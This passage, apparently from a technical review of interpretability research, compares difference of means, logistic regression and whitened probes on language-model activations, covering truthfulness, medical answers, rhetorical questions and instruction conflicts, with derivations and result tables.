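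Some of the remaining gap may come from using neighbours. Ten neighbours can belong to at most ten of the 30 characters, so at least 20 characters always tie at a score of zero, and ties pull the AUC towards 0.5. Comparing each example with one centroid per character would avoid these ties. The classifier also received standardised activations, whereas the corrections Sun and colleagues list for the cosine are subtracting the average, all-but-the-top, and scaling vectors to length 1. Scaling a vector does not change its cosine with another vector.

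The gap also depends on the task. When the same models were given single sentences labeled with five degrees of sentiment, logistic regression led by only 0.03 to 0.09. Sun and colleagues do not attribute the smaller gap to a single cause, because the two datasets also differ in size and in how closely related their examples are.

### Difference of means between the two

Tyagi and Heimersheim describe their cosine score as distinct from difference of means, because it subtracts two similarities and does not project a vector onto a direction. The two are closer than that suggests. Dividing the lengths out of the formula gives

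cos(x, c⁺) − cos(x, c⁻) = (x / |x|) · (c⁺ / |c⁺| − c⁻ / |c⁻|)

This is a projection of x, scaled to length 1, onto a fixed direction. If the two centroids are equally long, that direction is the difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻. If the activations are also equally long, the two methods rank every example the same way.

Difference of means is also related to logistic regression, because training from zero weights first moves the weights along μ⁺ − μ⁻, as the section on erasing gender showed. A very strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so their direction stays close to μ⁺ − μ⁻. A weaker penalty lets training adjust each weight further to fit the data.

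Difference of means also helps to explain the results with extra negatives. If individual examples scatter around their centroid with variance σ², the error in the difference of means has variance

σ² (1/n⁺ + 1/n⁻)

With three positives and three negatives, this variance is 0.67σ². With three positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.33σ², the same as with six of each. Adding unlimited negatives can therefore at most halve the variance, which doubling both classes would also do. With 100 of each, the variance is only 0.02σ², so more examples could reduce it only slightly. The calculation applies approximately to the cosine score but not to the trained probes, which made up an unknown share of the best five.

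Difference of means fits no weights, so it keeps every average difference between the classes. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) gives an example with two short programs for the same task. The wrong one loops over the wrong positions in a list, but it also uses different variable names and a different style. The difference between the two programs' vectors mixes all three.

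To isolate correctness, they fitted directions to pairs of programs that differed only by a small, deliberately introduced bug, but these directions were no better. On one benchmark, a direction separated the artificial pairs with high accuracy but did not work for choosing among complete programs written by a model. Training on closely matched pairs does not help if the direction is then used on examples that differ in many other ways.

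### What whitening does to the direction

For new data of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark use a variant of difference of means, Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the within-class covariance. This has the same effect as whitening the activations with Σ and then taking the difference of means.

In an invented example, each activation has two numbers. The first is 10 higher on average in the positive class, but has a standard deviation of 10 within each class. The second is only 1 higher, but has a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference of means, (10, 1), points almost entirely along the first number. Whitening divides each difference by that number's variance, which gives 10/100 = 0.1 and 1/0.0625 = 16. The new direction, (0.1, 16), points almost entirely along the second number, which separates the classes more reliably.

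Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, set out the textbook results behind this. With δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, a direction w separates the classes by

s(w) = (w · δ) / √(wᵀΣw)

Here s is the distance between the class averages along w, measured in standard deviations. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the AUC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The direction Σ⁻¹δ gives the largest possible s. In the example, s is 1.0 for the plain difference of means and 4.1 for the whitened one, so the AUC rises from 0.76 to more than 0.99.

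The improvement depends on a good estimate of Σ, which requires many examples. An activation in Llama 3.3 has 8,192 numbers. With 340 negatives and a few positives from MASK, the estimated variance would be zero in more than 7,000 directions, and Σ would have no inverse. Researchers avoid this by adding a small constant to the variances or by working with fewer dimensions. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) computes the whitened direction in the 200 dimensions with the most variation and uses it only to measure accuracy. It traces how a model builds up a concept with the plain difference of means, which has more effect on the model's output. Tyagi and Heimersheim leave tests of both versions to future work.

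### New styles, new datasets

Three studies from 2026 directly compare difference of means with logistic regression. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on four models with two to eight billion parameters to tell right from wrong answers to medical exam questions. Logistic regression reached an average AUC of 0.775 on new questions from the same exam, written in textbook style. The table shows how much its AUC fell when the test data differed in one respect.

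| Change from the training data | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | −0.03 |
| Same facts rewritten for patients, as clinical notes or in slang | −0.10 |
| Medical questions from MMLU, another benchmark | −0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exams | −0.21 |

On MedMCQA the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the style of the training exam made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). Mishra and colleagues conclude by elimination that the cause is how the exam's questions and wrong answers were constructed. But unlike Tyagi and Heimersheim, they did not filter their randomly sampled questions for what the models know. If the models know fewer of the answers on MedMCQA, a probe for truth would do worse there even if its direction were general.

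When the writing style changed, the AUC of difference of means fell by 0.075 on average, slightly less than the 0.095 drop for logistic regression. On clinical notes, the hardest style, its AUC was 0.07 higher. The penalty on logistic regression's weights was probably too weak for 800 training examples with thousands of numbers each, so the classifier picked up details of the textbook style. Mishra and colleagues think the penalty itself caused this overfitting, but a stronger penalty would have moved logistic regression towards the difference of means.

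For rhetorical questions, the ranking of probe types depends on where the test data come from. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish rhetorical questions from ones that ask for information, using a Twitter dataset and a Reddit dataset. On Twitter, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.9, clearly above difference of means. The two were much closer on Reddit, which had only 384 training examples compared with 3,200 for Twitter. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, all the probes scored around 0.7 to 0.8.

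The largest differences appear in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a study of conflicting instructions by Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026). For example, a developer's system message might tell a model to answer in JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain text. The benchmark has 41 such conflicts and tests each in both directions, swapping which side asks for which option. The probes use Llama 3.1's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which side the model will obey. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes, at each method's best layer. The surface-feature classifier's only inputs are which conflict is being tested, how the system and user messages are phrased, and which side asks for which option.

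| Model | Surface features | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Whitened difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The whitened scores for the other two models come from response tokens, the last for Qwen2.5 and the first for gpt-oss. Qwen2.5 has already obeyed one side by the last token, so its score of 0.95 does not measure how well that choice can be predicted in advance.

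Plain difference of means does no better here than a classifier that doesn't use the model at all. Whitening adds 16 to 21 points with the same labels and the same two centroids. So a centroid-based method may fail because it gives noisy dimensions too much influence, even when the activations contain the information.

### When classifiers point in different directions

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare the directions that different classifiers find. In Llama 3.1, the average cosine was 0.02 between the plain and whitened differences of means, 0.07 between the plain version and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the whitened version and logistic regression. The other two models gave similar results. The two differences of means are nearly as close to a right angle as two random directions would be, although both come from the same examples.

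Such a low cosine is less surprising than it seems. In the invented example, (10, 1) and (0.1, 16) have a cosine of 0.11 although both separate the classes. If the activations vary κ times as much (in variance) in one direction as in another, whitening can lower the cosine between the old and new directions to

2√κ / (1 + κ)

This is 0.02 when κ = 10,000, which corresponds to a hundredfold difference in standard deviation. A difference of that size is plausible because many language models have a few dominant dimensions.

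A better measure of agreement takes into account how the data vary. For two directions u and v, it is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where Σ is now the covariance of all the test data, both classes together. This equals the correlation between the scores that the two classifiers give to the same examples. In the invented example it is 0.50, not 0.11.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to predict how well classifiers trained on one of several kinds of falsehood in Llama 3.3 would detect another. The weighted cosine between the classifiers trained on each kind explained 98% of the variation in AUC, while the plain cosine explained 56%. A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte covered three models and added gender and general language tasks. There, the weighted cosine explained more than 93% of the variation in every case,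 and the plain cosine explained between 6% and 72%.

The follow-up also proves that the relationship should be nearly linear, because both the AUC and the weighted cosine depend on the same separation s. The weighted cosine has limited practical use for prediction, since it needs a classifier trained on labelled data from the new domain, and anyone who has those labels can test the old classifier on them. It does show that a low plain cosine is poor evidence that two classifiers will disagree. The share explained fell to 79% when the reference direction was a difference of means, so the measure works best with logistic regression and whitened directions.

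Poor transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks a general direction for truth either. Classifiers trained on ordinary true and false statements scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, yet one classifier trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each. But this doesn't prove that the model has a single representation of truth, because if one number tracked factual truth and another tracked sycophancy, a classifier could add them and work for both. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues mention this as a possible reason that altering the activations along the general direction did not make the model more accurate, while using most of the specialised directions did.

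Classifiers with similar accuracy can pick out different examples. In the study of rhetorical questions, directions learned from Twitter and Reddit had cosine similarities of about 0.2 to 0.4. When both ranked the same questions, their top fifths often had less than a third of their examples in common (a Jaccard index below 0.2). One direction gave higher scores to long arguments built around rhetorical questions, and the other to short remarks such as "Wait, what?"

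Yao, Anand and colleagues support this contrast with passage length. The top 1% of Reddit passages averaged 189 tokens when ranked by the Reddit direction and 126 when ranked by the Twitter direction. But the average passage in that dataset has 59 tokens, so both directions tend to rank long passages higher. Length may be part of what transfers between the two datasets.

They also found that the rankings overlapped more at the bottom than at the top, and concluded that rhetorical questions are more varied than informational ones. For Reddit, the class sizes could explain much of the difference in overlap. About 63% of its questions are rhetorical, so two accurate classifiers draw their top fifth from a large pool of rhetorical questions and their bottom fifth from a smaller pool of informational ones. If they ranked questions at random within each class, the overlap would be about 0.19 at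 the top and 0.37 at the bottom.

Directions that differ in angle can also differ in their effect on a model. In Llama 3.1, Balp-Straffon and colleagues raised the share of responses that obey the system message from 13% to 53% by adding the average of four logistic regression directions, each trained on one conflict. The whitened direction separated the outcomes best, but adding it raised the share only to 16%. Directions with a low cosine similarity can also have similar effects. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found that directions obtained with different types of prompt pointed different ways but worked about equally well.

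### How much the surface features explain

The surface-feature classifier shows that a score of 0.81 can be almost meaningless, so Balp-Straffon and colleagues are right to compare their probes with it rather than with chance. On Llama 3.1, they attribute the 17-point gap between 0.80 and 0.97 to the activations. This is probably too generous, because the classifier is a logistic regression that adds up a separate score for each feature and so misses interactions between them.

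Suppose a model always prefers plain text to JSON and the present tense to the past, whoever asks for them. In the forward version of the two conflicts, the system message asks for JSON and for the present tense. In the reversed version, it asks for plain text and the past tense. The system then wins the reversed JSON conflict and the forward tense conflict, and the user wins the other two. But with separate scores,

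score(JSON, reversed) + score(tense, forward) = score(JSON, forward) + score(tense, reversed)

The classifier therefore can't get all four right, even though the conflict and its direction together predict the model's behaviour perfectly. Linear classifiers couldn't match "banana" with "fruit" rather than "animal" because they used the same kind of sum. Giving the classifier a separate weight for each combination of conflict and direction would solve the problem, and this baseline might come considerably closer to the probes' performance.

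Results on new kinds of conflict also suggest that the probes rely partly on such preferences. Balp-Straffon and colleagues grouped the conflicts into categories, such as formatting and language, then trained the whitened probe on one category and tested it on another. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.50 in Qwen2.5, which is chance, and 0.56 in gpt-oss. When trained and tested within a single category, it averaged 0.68 and 0.65, far below the 0.95 and 0.93 it reached on all conflicts together. Smaller training sets may account for some of that drop, but a probe that had found a general signal for which side will win should have kept more of its accuracy. The drop fits better with a probe that had learned which instructions each model tends to follow.
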